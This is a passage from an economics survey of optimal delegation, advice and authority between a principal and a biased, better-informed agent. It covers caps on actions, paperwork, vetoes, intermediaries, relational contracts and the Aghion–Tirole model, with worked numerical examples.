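The actions the agent actually takes range from b, his preferred action in the lowest state, to 1 − b. This range shrinks from both ends as the bias grows. At a bias of 1/2, only the action 1/2 is left, because even an agent who sees a state of 0 wants 1/2, which the principal would choose without him.

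The cap matters little when the bias is small. Compared with full delegation, the best cap reduces the principal's loss by 13% at a bias of 0.1 and by a third at 0.25. Once the bias exceeds about 0.29, full delegation is worse for her than deciding without information, but delegating under the best cap remains better until the bias reaches 0.5. At a bias of 0.25, where cheap talk conveys nothing, delegating under the best cap still halves her loss compared with deciding without information.

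### Other distributions and biases

The standard example assumes that every state is equally likely and that the bias is the same in all of them. Alonso and Matouschek keep the squared losses but allow any distribution of states and let the bias vary with the state.

Delegation can improve on the action the principal would choose alone only if there is some state z in which the agent's favourite action is higher than what she would want on average in the states below z, and lower than what she would want on average in the states above z. If there is, she can offer him two actions, one on each side of his favourite in state z and equally far from it. He picks the lower action when the state is below z and the higher one when it is above. With the right spacing, this pair gives her a smaller loss than any single action would.

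The condition is simpler when the bias is constant and the distribution is reasonably smooth. Ball and Gao show that the agent should then have some discretion if his bias is smaller than the distance between the average state and the lowest one. That distance is 1/2 in the standard example. If low states are instead more likely than high ones, with a density that falls linearly to zero at 1, the average state is 1/3 and the agent loses all discretion at a bias of 1/3. Agents with a smaller bias keep some discretion, but less than in the standard example, because high states are rare and a request for a high action is more likely to come from an agent who is exaggerating. At a bias of 0.1, the best cap is 0.8 instead of 0.9.

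Alonso and Matouschek also give a necessary and sufficient condition for the best list to be a single interval, and show that it holds when preferences are sufficiently aligned. This is because a gap in the list holds the action down in some states and pushes it up in others. Under a uniform distribution, the two sets of states are equally likely. If the density falls steeply, the lower states, where the gap holds the action down, are much more likely. The gap then reduces the agent's average overshoot, which may outweigh the poorer fit between action and state.

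For a constant bias b, Ball and Gao state that an interval is best as long as the density never falls at a proportional rate faster than 1/b. Gaps can help only if the density falls faster than that somewhere. The density could shrink by a factor of 2.7 over every tenth of the range at a bias of 0.1, or over every hundredth at a bias of 0.01, and still meet this condition. For almost any smooth distribution, a small enough bias therefore guarantees that the principal needs only a cap.

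Kleiner (2022), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, proves that when the bias is constant and the logarithm of the density is concave, the principal does best by permitting a single interval of actions or a single action. Uniform and normal densities both meet this condition. The result holds even if the bias is large and the principal can use lotteries.

Delegation applies to price regulation, where a monopolist knows its costs better than the regulator does and wants a higher price than the regulator would choose. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, show that if demand is linear and the distribution of costs has a single peak, the regulator should set a price cap and let the firm choose any price up to it. The best cap is higher if the firm can shut down, because a low cap would drive out high-cost firms.

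A principal may not know the distribution, for instance when a firm enters a new market. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, study a principal who judges each rule by the worst expected loss that any distribution could produce. Lotteries now help her, because making some actions riskier discourages the agent from claiming higher states. The improvement is tiny when the bias is small. At a bias of 0.1, a cap of 0.9 limits her worst expected loss to 0.01, and by their formula the best lottery lowers this by about a hundredth of one per cent. At a bias of 0.4, the best lottery lowers her worst expected loss from 0.16 to 0.126.

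### When closer alignment does not bring more discretion

In the standard example, the list for a less biased agent always includes every action that a more biased agent would choose from his own list. Political scientists use the term Ally Principle for the general idea that closer allies should get more discretion. The principle is a sensible starting point, but small changes to the model can make it false.

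Anesi and Seidmann keep the standard preferences but assume a finite number of evenly spaced states. Suppose there are three equally likely states, 0, 1/2 and 1. If the bias is at most 1/4, the principal can offer exactly those three actions and the agent will always pick the one that matches the state, because the next action up is at least as far from what he wants.

At a bias of 0.3, this list no longer works, because in state 0 the agent wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0. By Anesi and Seidmann's formula, the best list is then 0.033, 0.567 and 1.033. The agent is indifferent between the two lower actions in state 0 and between the two higher ones in state 1/2, so he is willing to choose the action meant for each state. At a bias of 0.4, the best list is 0.1, 0.7 and 1.1. The agent still has three options, all higher than at 0.3, and his actions vary slightly more, with a variance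 of 0.169 instead of 0.167. The principal removes an option only when the bias reaches 1/2.

The lists need these gaps because if she also permitted an action between 0.1 and 0.7, the agent with a bias of 0.4 would choose it in state 0. Anesi and Seidmann compare the gaps to a judge's instruction that jurors may convict on a lesser charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. The instruction rules out a compromise verdict when the evidence on the more serious charge is unclear.

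The highest option in both lists is above 1, which is more than the principal would ever want. She includes it because it makes the agent willing to choose a lower action in state 1/2 than he otherwise would. Anesi and Seidmann suggest that academic tenure may work similarly, with a university making its dean offer overly generous terms to good candidates so that he will dismiss the bad ones.

The principal still prefers a less biased agent. Her loss is about 0.002 at a bias of 0.3 and 0.02 at a bias of 0.4. The Ally Principle holds here for choosing whom to appoint, but not for deciding how much discretion to give the agent.

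She may also prefer an agent who knows less. Suppose an agent in the standard example has a bias of 0.1 and can tell only which fifth of the range contains the state. She lets him choose among the five midpoints, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the state is in the lowest fifth, he wants an action of 0.2 on average, so he is indifferent between 0.1 and 0.3 and is willing to choose 0.1. The same is true of the other fifths, except the highest, where he strictly prefers the right midpoint. Her loss is 0.0033, compared with 0.0087 from a fully informed agent with the same bias. She does better because an agent who cannot see small differences between states cannot exaggerate by small amounts. Anesi and Seidmann credit Ivanov with showing that, in the standard example, some less informed agent outperforms a fully informed one whenever delegation is worthwhile.

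**A bias that changes with the state.** An agent may agree with the principal when the state is 1/2 but be too cautious in all other states. If he wants 3/8 + x/4 in state x, his favourite action rises only from 0.375 to 0.625 as the state goes from 0 to 1. The principal loses 0.047 under full delegation. If she permits only 0.25 and 0.75, he chooses 0.25 in states below 1/2 and 0.75 in states above it, and her loss falls to 0.021. Both actions are more extreme than anything he would choose freely, but the one closer to his favourite is also closer to hers. Melumad and Shibano found that two permitted actions are best when states are equally likely and the bias changes strongly enough from one state to the next.

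Whether this agent has less discretion than a better-aligned one depends on how one measures it. An agent whose favourite action moves half as fast as the state can have full discretion, and his choices then range from 0.25 to 0.75. The more cautious agent can choose only 0.25 or 0.75, but the variance of his actions is three times as large (0.0625 instead of 0.0208). Making him even more cautious changes nothing further, because an agent whose favourite action barely moves would still choose correctly between the two, and the principal's loss would remain at 0.021.

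The models so far assume that the agent already has his information. In Ball and Gao's model, he starts out knowing no more than the principal and decides how much effort to spend on an experiment. More effort makes the experiment more likely to reveal the state, and if it fails he learns nothing. The list of permitted actions now has to give the agent a reason to learn the state as well as restrain his bias.

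A gap can provide that reason even if the agent has no bias. An unbiased agent with full discretion loses nothing if he learns the state. If he learns nothing, he chooses 1/2 and loses 0.083 on average. If the principal bans all actions strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, the ignorant agent has to choose 0.4 or 0.6, and his average loss rises to 0.093. An informed agent loses only 0.0007 on average, because the ban affects him in just one state in five. The ban therefore makes learning about 11% more valuable to him. Dezső Szalay showed in 2005 that under certain conditions the best list of permitted actions for an unbiased agent has a gap of this kind, so full discretion is not always best even when the agent is perfectly aligned.

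The gap also hurts the principal whenever the experiment fails, but a small bias can prevent this. An ignorant agent with a bias of 0.05 wants 0.55. If the principal bans the actions strictly between 0.5 and 0.6, he likes 0.5 and 0.6 equally and is willing to choose 0.5, which is what she would choose without any information. Failing to learn is then worse for him than it would be without the ban, but she still gets the action she prefers.

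For this reason, Ball and Gao find that the principal sometimes prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. In their version of the standard example, the bias she most prefers depends on how hard it is for the agent to learn, and it never exceeds about 0.045. She prefers some bias only if learning is easy enough that an unbiased agent with full discretion would succeed at least 63% of the time. Her largest gain from the bias is about 0.0007. The result is an exception to the usual preference for close alignment, but it does not support choosing a strongly biased agent.

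In the same example, when the agent's bias is at most 1/4, the best list of permitted actions has a gap around the action he would prefer without learning the state. This holds at any cost of learning. With larger biases, a plain cap is sometimes best. If learning is very costly, the principal may add one isolated high action that both of them consider too high in every state. Only an agent who has learned that the state is very high would choose this action, so allowing it rewards him for learning the state.

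### Paperwork as a deterrent

A principal can make an action tedious instead of forbidding it. A manager who asks for a larger budget may have to fill in more forms and collect more signatures, and a university may require a short proposal for a small grant that it gives to nearly everyone who applies. In *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, Ambrus and Egorov (2009) study such requirements, assuming they are pure waste. The agent has to be willing to take the job, so the principal must pay him a higher fixed wage if she expects to give him more paperwork.

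Enough paperwork could make the agent choose the action the principal wants in every state. In the standard example, the burden would have to grow by 2b for each unit by which the action rises, for the same reason that Ottaviani's honesty fee had to fall by 2b per unit. At a bias of 0.1, the burden on the agent would average 0.1, which the principal would have to add to his wage. Full delegation would reduce her payoff by only 0.01, so it is better for her than removing the bias completely.

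A smaller amount of paperwork can still be worthwhile if the decision matters more to the principal than to the agent. Ambrus and Egorov multiply the principal's squared error by a number A, which measures how much the decision matters to her relative to the agent. If A is at most 1, the best contract has a cap and no paperwork. When A equals 1 and the bias is 0.1, the cap is 1 instead of 0.9, because she has to compensate the agent through his wage for actions he dislikes.

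If A is 4, their formulas give a different contract. The agent may choose any action up to 0.7 without paperwork, and the paperwork increases steadily for actions between 0.7 and 1. When the state is 0.8, he chooses 0.85, halfway between the principal's preferred action and his own. Delegation sets without paperwork cannot produce such compromises across a continuous range of states. As A rises further, the range of actions that need no paperwork shrinks, and his choices move closer to the ones she wants.

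This pattern depends on the distribution of states. If some middle states are very unlikely, the best contract may make the agent take an action in them that is too high even for him. The principal accepts this poor result because it lets her reduce the paperwork to zero and start again for higher states. Otherwise the paperwork she imposed in low states would carry over to all higher states, and she would have to pay for it in his wage.

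Ambrus and Egorov also allow bonuses, subject to a minimum wage. Raising the minimum makes employers more likely to replace bonuses with paperwork, because an employee who already earns more than he needs to accept the job will do some extra paperwork without more pay.

### Linking two decisions

An agent often makes several decisions for the same principal. Suppose a manager runs two projects with independent states and wants to spend 0.5 more on each than the principal does. If the principal sets a separate limit for each project, she should give him no discretion and spend 1/2 on both.

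Kleiner shows that the principal can do better by requiring the manager to spend exactly 1 on the two projects together and letting him divide it. Suppose the states are 0.8 and 0.4, which are also the amounts the principal wants to spend. The manager would like to spend 1.3 and 0.9. Since he can't, he spends 0.7 and 0.3, which preserves the difference of 0.4 between the projects. The principal gets the difference she wants, but the total is 1 instead of 1.2.

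Fixing the total works because the manager wants to overspend equally on both projects and has no wish to favour either, so she can let him divide the money. Her expected loss is 1/24 (about 0.042) per project whatever the size of the bias, half of what she would lose by ignoring him. Fixing the total is the best rule for any bias of 1/2 or more, and it does better than two separate caps for any bias above 1/4. For biases below 1/2, Kleiner finds that the best list has a curved boundary, along which the manager can trade more spending on one project for less on the other at a varying rate.

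The gain depends on the principal knowing something about how the two states are related. McGovern and colleagues consider two similar decisions and a principal who knows neither the distribution of the states nor how they are related. If she again judges rules by the worst case, linking the decisions gains her nothing, because in that case the two states are always equal. The manager then has no difference to report and would divide the total in half.

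## Choosing between asking for advice and handing over the decision

A principal who can enforce a list of permitted actions doesn't need to rely on advice. Many principals cannot enforce such a list, and must either listen to the better-informed party and then decide, or give him the decision. Wouter Dessein showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that the principal does better to delegate than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty.

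In the standard example, the principal's expected losses are:

| Bias b | Deciding alone | Best advice | Full delegation | Delegation with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0833 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.10 | 0.0833 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

Advice is informative only when the bias is below 1/4. Full delegation is better for the principal than deciding alone up to a bias of 1/(2√3), or about 0.289, and delegation with the best cap is better up to 1/2. When the bias is between 0.25 and 0.289, the principal would learn nothing from the agent's advice, but she still gains by letting him decide.

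Ottaviani shows that in this example full delegation beats advice at every bias where advice conveys anything. If the advisor reveals N intervals, the loss from advice exceeds the loss from full delegation by

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 4)/3,

which is positive whenever N is at least two. The advisor prefers delegation as well. At a bias of 0.1, his expected loss is 0.041 when he advises and zero when he decides.

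These thresholds are fractions of the range of possible states, so if the state could lie anywhere from 0 to 10, full delegation would beat deciding alone up to a bias of about 2.89. A principal who knows less about the state should accept a larger bias in an agent.

### Why distrust costs more than the bias

When the bias b is small, the principal loses about b/3 by asking for advice and b² by fully delegating the decision. At a bias of 0.01, her loss from advice is about 33 times her loss from delegation. Delegating would make every action 0.01 too high, which hardly matters. If she keeps the decision, the advisor knows that she will not follow his wishes, so he can only give vague advice, and she loses far more from the vagueness than she would from the bias.

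The b/3 comes from the lengths of the intervals. Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so when there are many, the interval around state x is roughly √(8bx) long. The principal's expected loss there is the squared length divided by 12, or 2bx/3, which averages b/3 over all states. Because the length depends on the square root of the bias, advice improves slowly as the bias falls, and dividing the bias by 100 makes the intervals only about 10 times shorter.

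Alonso (2009), in *Shared Control and Strategic Communication*, points out that it seems odd for the principal to prefer delegation most when the conflict of interest is small, since that is also when communication is most informative. Both improve as the bias shrinks, but delegation improves faster.

Foerster and Habermacher summarise Dessein's result as a trade-off in which a decision-maker delegates to avoid losing information, but may keep authority and accept noisy advice when objectives differ considerably. The standard example contains only the first half of this trade-off. As the advisor's bias grows, the advisor stops conveying any information before full delegation becomes worse than deciding alone, so noisy but useful advice is never the best option. It can be the best option only with other preferences or distributions.

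Ottaviani considers an advisor who sometimes sees the true state and sometimes sees an unrelated number, without knowing which. Full delegation is still better for the principal than asking for advice whenever the advice would be informative. If the advisor's bias is 0.1 and he sees the true state half the time, the principal loses about 0.078 with advice and 0.073 with full delegation. Most of the loss in both cases comes from the advisor's imperfect information, so the choice matters less than it would if he always saw the true state.

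### Vetoes and intermediaries

A wary principal might delegate the decision but keep a veto. Dessein finds that keeping the veto typically makes her worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

Suppose the agent's bias is 0.1 and he proposes an action, which the principal can either accept or replace with a default of 1/2. If he always proposed his favourite action, she could infer the state from it, and she would veto it whenever the state was within 0.1 of 1/2, because the default would then be closer to what she wants. An agent who sees a state of 0.55 wants 0.65 but expects a veto if he proposes it, so he proposes a higher action to make her think the state is higher. She allows for this, so proposals modestly above the default are no longer credible.

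In one equilibrium of this game, states between 0.4 and 0.6 lead to the default, and states between 0.6 and 0.8 lead to an action of 0.9. In the remaining states, the agent gets his favourite action. The principal's loss is 0.0153, compared with 0.01 if she had given up the veto. Her loss is smaller in other equilibria, so this number is only an illustration, but the veto hurts her by making the agent's proposals less informative. At a bias of 0.4, the agent's choices would hurt her more. Full delegation would give her a loss of 0.16, while with a veto she can always fall back on 1/2 and lose no more than 0.083.

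A principal with a veto can reach the best outcome if she chooses the default carefully, according to a result by Mylovanov cited in *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014). For example, a default of 0.9 works when the bias is 0.1. In states below 0.8, the agent's favourite is 0.1 away from hers and the default is further away, so she accepts his proposal. In higher states the default is at least as close, so she imposes it. The result is the same as with the best cap, but she never has to act against her own wishes. The paper also mentions a model by Marino in which a veto beats delegation even at small biases, because it discourages the agent from proposing certain low-quality projects.

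Dessein's other half-measure is to give the decision to an intermediary whose preferences lie between the principal's and the agent's. An early version of *Authority and Communication in Organizations* explains that an intermediary limits the loss of control while preserving enough communication. Suppose the agent's bias is 0.25, so that he would tell the principal nothing. If she gives the decision to an intermediary with a bias of 0.125, the agent's preferred action is only 0.125 above the intermediary's, and he is willing to reveal whether the state is above or below 0.25. The intermediary then chooses an action 0.125 higher than the principal would. Her loss is 0.052, compared with 0.0625 if she delegates fully to the agent and 0.083 if she decides alone.

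In the standard example, an intermediary helps only if the agent's bias is above 1/6. With a smaller bias, the information lost in communication between the agent and the intermediary outweighs the extra control. The arrangement also fails if the intermediary can hand the decision to the agent. He would lose 0.036 by listening to the agent and only 0.016 by letting the agent decide, so he would delegate for the same reason that the principal would.

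Liang allows this kind of onward delegation in *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*. A minister gives a senior official a range of actions, and the official may let an informed junior choose within it. If the senior's bias lies between the minister's zero and the junior's bias, the minister sets the cap she would have set for the junior, the senior passes on the whole range, and the minister gets the best outcome a cap can give her. If the senior's bias runs in the opposite direction to the junior's, he narrows the range. With a junior at +0.1 and a senior at −0.1, the senior lowers the cap from 0.9 to 0.7, and the minister's loss rises from 0.0087 to 0.0153. A senior who is more biased than the junior forbids low actions that the minister would have welcomed. Liang finds that for some combinations of biases, the minister does better to keep the decision and hear the junior's information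 through the senior.

### Cases that favour advice

Dessein's result depends on the advisor being able to exaggerate slightly, which he can do when the decision is a number but not when it is yes or no. The principal's defence against slight exaggeration destroys the information in the advice.

Garfagnini and colleagues study a project that is either good or bad. In a simple version of their model, the agent learns the probability that the project is good, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A good project gives the principal 1 and the agent 1.5, a bad one gives each of them −1, and a rejected one gives both 0. The agent therefore wants to accept any project with at least a 40% chance of being good, while the principal would require 50%.

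If she asks for a recommendation, he says "accept" whenever the chance is at least 40%. She knows that some of these projects fall below her standard, but their average chance is 70%, so she follows the recommendation. She also follows him when he says "reject". The outcome is exactly what he would have chosen himself, so advice and delegation give her the same payoff. His bias leads to more projects being accepted than she would accept if she saw his evidence, whereas in the Crawford–Sobel model the bias leaves the average action unchanged.

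Asking for advice is strictly better than delegating when the advice conveys nothing, because the principal can ignore it. Suppose a bad project loses 2 instead of 1, so that she would reject a project she knew nothing about. If the agent's extra gain from a good project is above 3, he recommends so many poor projects that she rejects everything he recommends. Under delegation, she would have to accept those projects.

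**A principal with her own information.** The principal has further reason to ask for advice rather than delegate when she has evidence of her own, as a bank's underwriting department does when it reviews an application from a loan officer. She could decide alone when her evidence is strong in either direction and delegate the middling cases. Garfagnini and colleagues show that asking for a plain "accept" or "reject" does just as well, because the recommendation would sway her in those same middling cases. Advice does better than delegation if the agent can grade his recommendation, because she can then accept on fairly poor evidence after a strong endorsement and require better evidence after a lukewarm one.

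Asking the agent for advice or handing him the decision works better than requiring both parties to vote in favour. Under a unanimity rule, the agent's vote affects the outcome whenever the principal approves, including when her evidence is very good. He can therefore assume that the project is probably sound, so he approves more freely. His advice affects the outcome only when her own evidence is inconclusive, so he is more careful about what he recommends.

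The principal's own information also favours advice when the decision is a number. Suppose the right action is x plus a second quantity that only she sees and cannot communicate. Her loss from full delegation is then b² plus the variance of that quantity, while her loss from advice does not change. At a bias of 0.1, advice is better if the second quantity is uniformly distributed over a range more than half as wide as the range of x.

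**A bias that depends on the state.** The cautious agent from the discussion of delegation sets wants the action 3/8 + x/4 when the state is x, so he agrees with the principal only when the state is 1/2. As an advisor, he is willing to say truthfully whether the state is above or below 1/2. The principal chooses 0.25 if he says below and 0.75 if he says above. Advice therefore works as well for her as the best list of permitted actions, and better than full delegation.

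An agent who overreacts is even more informative. Suppose he wants 3x/2 − 1/4, so that he again agrees with her at 1/2 but wants a decision that is too high for her when the state is above 1/2 and too low when it is below. He will reveal whether the state is below 0.375, between 0.375 and 0.5, between 0.5 and 0.625, or higher. Her loss is then 0.009, compared with 0.021 under full delegation. The intervals can be very fine near 1/2, where the parties almost agree. Alonso finds a related contrast in his model, which has infinitely many equilibria if the agent wants to overstate the state but only finitely many if he wants to understate it.

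Alonso's model also has a principal who divides two connected decisions with the agent. If the decisions are complements, so that raising one makes raising the other more worthwhile, giving the agent one of them improves his advice on the other. The principal adjusts her decision to the one she expects from him, which brings it closer to what he wants and weakens his reason to mislead her. If the decisions are substitutes, the effect reverses, and she should leave both with the same party. Alonso finds that sharing can be best only if the decisions are complements and the agent tends to overstate.

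If the principal doesn't know which way the advisor leans, and both directions are equally likely, asking for advice can work as well as delegating with the best limits on the agent's choice. In Ottaviani's example, both give her a loss of 0.0087, compared with 0.01 under full delegation. Ottaviani conjectures that delegation still beats advice at small biases if she knows the bias is upward but not how large it is.

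Garfagnini and colleagues report a finding by Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty that if the advisor observes only one dimension of the state, either asking for advice or delegating may be better, even when the advisor's bias is small. With squared losses, this cannot happen if the unseen part is independent of x and simply adds to the action that both parties want, because it would then raise the principal's loss by the same amount under every arrangement. The finding must therefore depend on preferences of some other form.

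### What the principal can promise

Full delegation has the same effect as a binding promise to follow every recommendation. Ottaviani notes that a client whom everyone knows to be naive gets the same result, and that a sophisticated client would do best to commit to being naive if she could.

A principal who cannot delegate or promise to follow advice may still be able to make a weaker promise, by ruling out some of her own options in advance. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) study this case in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*. Suppose the bias is 0.2 and she leaves herself only the actions 0.29 and 0.71. The advisor says "low" when the state is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. She would ideally choose 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", but of the two remaining actions, she prefers the one he wants in each case. Her loss is 0.039, compared with 0.061 for ordinary advice and 0.040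 for full delegation. Keeping a third option would increase her loss at this bias. More generally, Kolotilin and colleagues find that the best set of options favours the advisor's preferences and need not be as large as possible.

### Paying for advice without promising to follow it

A principal who cannot commit to a decision can often still commit to a fee. For example, an investment bank's contract may set its fee for each project a company might undertake but leave the chief executive free to choose the project. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, work out the best contract of this kind when the fee cannot be negative.

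The fee of 2b(1 − x) from Ottaviani's calculation would make the advisor completely honest, but Krishna and Morgan prove that this is never the best contract. To keep him honest in the highest states, the principal must also raise his fee in all the lower ones, and what she learns in the highest states is not worth the expense. In the standard example, she should pay only for exact reports of low states, and in at most a quarter of all states.

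At a bias of 0.1, under their formula, she pays the advisor only when the state is below 0.2, and the fee falls from 0.05 to 0.01 as the state rises. Above 0.2, the advisor receives nothing and reveals only whether the state is above or below 0.4. Her total loss, including fees, is 0.025, compared with 0.031 from free advice and 0.01 from handing over the decision without payment. The contract beats full delegation only when the bias exceeds 0.244.

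If she can commit to the action as well as the fee, she returns to the cap of 0.9. She also pays a small fee in states below 0.1, where the agent accepts a compromise between her favourite action and his. At this bias, adding payments to the cap only reduces her loss from 0.0087 to 0.0085.

### Authority on loan

Full delegation assumes that the principal cannot take the decision back. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that inside an organisation the principal can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority rests only at the top and decision rights are "loaned, not owned". She can still delegate informally through a relational contract, an understanding that no court enforces but both sides respect because breaking it would hurt them later.

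Alonso and Matouschek's *Relational Delegation* (2004) calculates how much the principal must care about the future for such an understanding to hold. In the model, she deals with a new agent each period. He recommends an action, she decides, and the state then becomes public, so later agents can see whether she kept her word. If she overrules an agent whose recommendation she had promised to accept, later agents stop trusting her and give her only ordinary advice.

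When the agent recommends x + b, she can infer x and gain b² by choosing x instead. In each later period she then loses the difference between the loss from advice and the loss from delegation with the best cap. Let δ be the weight she gives to the next period's payoff relative to the current one. She keeps her word if

b² ≤ (δ/(1 − δ)) × (loss from advice − loss with the best cap).

At a bias of b = 0.1, the principal would gain 0.01 by overruling the agent and lose 0.022 in every later period, so a weight of 0.31 on future periods is enough to deter her. The required weight is 0.03 at a bias of 0.01, 0.56 at 0.2 and 0.95 at 0.4. Trust is easy to sustain when the bias is small because the gain from overruling the agent shrinks with b², while the later losses shrink only with b. A principal who expects to leave soon, or whose later agents cannot find out what she did, has less to lose than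 the formula assumes.

If the agent asks for more than 0.9, the principal learns only that the state is above 0.8. Her best choice is then 0.9, so she has no reason to break the cap. Alonso and Matouschek compare this arrangement with capital budgeting rules that let division managers approve investments up to a certain size and leave larger ones to their superiors.

A less patient principal can promise to move only partway toward the agent's preferred action. Suppose the agent's bias is 0.1 and she promises to choose an action 0.05 higher than she would like after each message. The agent then communicates as if his bias were 0.05, revealing three intervals instead of two. Her loss falls from 0.031 to 0.018, and a weight of 0.17 on the next period is enough for her to keep the promise.

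In Alonso and Matouschek's model, full delegation is never the best informal arrangement. If later agents would trust the principal to approve every recommendation, they would also trust her to approve every recommendation up to a cap, and she prefers the cap. They contrast this result with Dessein's analysis, which compares full delegation only with advice. A principal whose promises aren't credible enough may still benefit from giving up formal authority, which they call outsourcing.

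The long-lived party could instead be the advisor. Alonso and Matouschek discuss this case informally, using the example of British civil servants who advise one government after another. A patient enough advisor reports the state exactly, because if he lost his reputation, later governments would discount everything he says. At a bias of 0.1, he could gain 0.01 by exaggerating once, but would then lose 0.031 in every later period. He stays honest if he values a payoff in the next period at least 0.245 times as much as the same payoff now. The government then gets its preferred action every time without giving up any authority, which is better for it than any form of delegation to the same official.

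## Formal and real authority: the Aghion–Tirole model

In most of the models so far, one party is already better informed, and the problem is how much of that information influences the decision. Aghion and Tirole start earlier, when neither party is informed and each must spend effort to learn. Who has the right to decide affects how much each party learns, and therefore which one ends up better informed.

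### Two people looking for a project

A principal hires an agent to find a project. There are at least three candidate projects, which all look the same at first, and the principal and agent can carry out at most one. If they do nothing, both get a payoff of zero. Each of them would lose so much from at least one of the projects that neither would choose at random.

The principal's favourite project earns her B. The agent's favourite gives him a private benefit b, such as pleasant work or better career prospects. If his favourite goes ahead, she expects αB, and if hers goes ahead, he expects βb. The congruence parameters α and β are both above 0 and at most 1. The agent receives a flat wage.

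The model has four steps:

1. The principal keeps formal authority, the right to choose the project, or gives it to the agent.
2. Both investigate. She learns the payoffs of every project with probability E, at a cost of g_P(E), and he does so with probability e, at a cost of g_A(e). Otherwise they learn nothing.
3. The party without formal authority reports as much of his or her findings as he or she likes.
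4. The party with formal authority chooses.

Suppose the principal keeps formal authority. If she has learned the payoffs, she picks her own favourite and has no use for the agent's advice. If she has learned nothing and he proposes a project, she approves it. She knows that he is proposing his own favourite, but she expects αB from it, which is better than nothing, and choosing a different project blindly could be disastrous. In these cases the agent has real authority, even though she could overrule him. The expected payoffs are:

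- principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)
- agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

If the agent holds formal authority, he picks his favourite whenever he has learned the payoffs, and follows her suggestion when only she has. The payoffs become:

- principal: eαB + (1 − e)EB − g_P(E)
- agent: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g_A(e)

Approving unchecked proposals makes sense only because α is positive. If the agent's favourite project hurt the principal on average, she would refuse everything she had not examined. Aghion and Tirole also describe a case where one of the projects the agent might like would harm the principal, and the agent can prove what he knows. An uninformed principal can then withhold approval until the agent shows that his proposal is not the harmful one.

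### Control and initiative

If both parties' efforts were fixed, formal authority would matter only when both had learned the payoffs and disagreed. Keeping it would be worth Ee(1 − α)B to the principal, which is never negative, so she would not give it up without getting something in return.

But the efforts are not fixed. Each party investigates until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. Writing g′ for the cost of a little more effort, the conditions are:

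| Who has formal authority | Principal's effort | Agent's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | (1 − αe)B = g_P′(E) | (1 − E)b = g_A′(e) |
| Agent | (1 − e)B = g_P′(E) | (1 − βE)b = g_A′(e) |

When the principal holds formal authority, the agent's findings matter only if she has learned nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. The more likely she is to overrule him, the less reason he has to investigate. If the agent holds formal authority, his findings always count, so he investigates harder, and she investigates less because he may ignore what she finds. By delegating, the principal therefore gives up control in exchange for more initiative from the agent.

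For example, suppose B and b are both 1, the effort costs are E² and e², and both congruence parameters are 0.5. If the principal keeps authority, the conditions are 1 − 0.5e = 2E and 1 − E = 2e. She learns the payoffs with probability 0.43, and the agent learns them with probability 0.29. If she gives the agent authority, these probabilities swap.

| Congruence | Higher and lower chance of learning | Principal's payoff if she keeps authority | Principal's payoff if she gives it up |
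|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49, 0.26 | 0.263 | 0.114 |
| 0.5 | 0.43, 0.29 | 0.327 | 0.296 |
| 0.7 | 0.39, 0.30 | 0.367 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.416 | 0.423 |
| 1.0 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.444 | 0.444 |

The party with formal authority has the higher chance of learning in every row except the last, where the chances are equal. At a congruence of 0.5, the principal would lose 0.061 by giving up authority if nobody's effort changed. The change in efforts recovers only 0.031 of that, so delegating leaves the principal worse off. At 0.9, the principal loses only 0.011 by giving up authority and gains 0.019 from the change in efforts, so delegating is better.

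Delegating raises the principal's payoff once congruence exceeds about 0.70, but by at most 0.008. If congruence is 0.1, delegating reduces her payoff by more than half. In this example, then, a principal who is unsure how far she agrees with her agent should lean towards keeping control. The sizes of these gains and losses depend on the cost functions, and the case for delegating would be stronger if the agent's effort responded more strongly to authority.

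In Dessein's model, close alignment also favours delegation, but the reason is that delegating avoids garbled advice. In the Aghion–Tirole model, an uninformed principal approves whatever the agent proposes, so the agent has no reason to garble his advice, and delegation helps because the agent finds out more.

The argument depends on the principal not knowing in advance what a good project looks like. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with monitoring, as when a tax authority inspects returns. The tax authority already knows what cheating is, and more inspection makes taxpayers behave better. In a project search, more investigation by the principal makes the agent's work less likely to matter, so the agent does less.

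A principal who is already well informed also gains little from the agent's initiative. If she knows the payoffs from experience with a probability of at least α, she prefers that an agent with formal authority learn nothing, because his choice would replace a better one of her own. Aghion and Tirole expect firms to keep authority over their core business for this reason.

Delegation can also make a job attractive. An employee may accept lower pay if he can decide matters that he cares about but his employer does not, such as his clothes and hair. With efforts fixed, the employer should keep the decisions for which the employer's stake, B(1 − α), is large compared with the employee's, b(1 − β). This seems to fit how companies leave purchasing to their divisions and keep advertising and union negotiations at headquarters, though Aghion and Tirole offer it as casual observation and call for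 proper tests.

### Gaining real authority without a transfer

An agent's real authority can grow while the principal keeps every formal right, most simply when the principal is overloaded. Suppose her cost of investigating doubles to 2E². At a congruence of 0.5, her chance of learning the payoffs falls from 0.43 to 0.20, and the agent's rises from 0.29 to 0.40. The chance that she approves a proposal without knowing what it is worth to her doubles from 0.16 to 0.32, and her payoff falls from 0.327 to 0.280.

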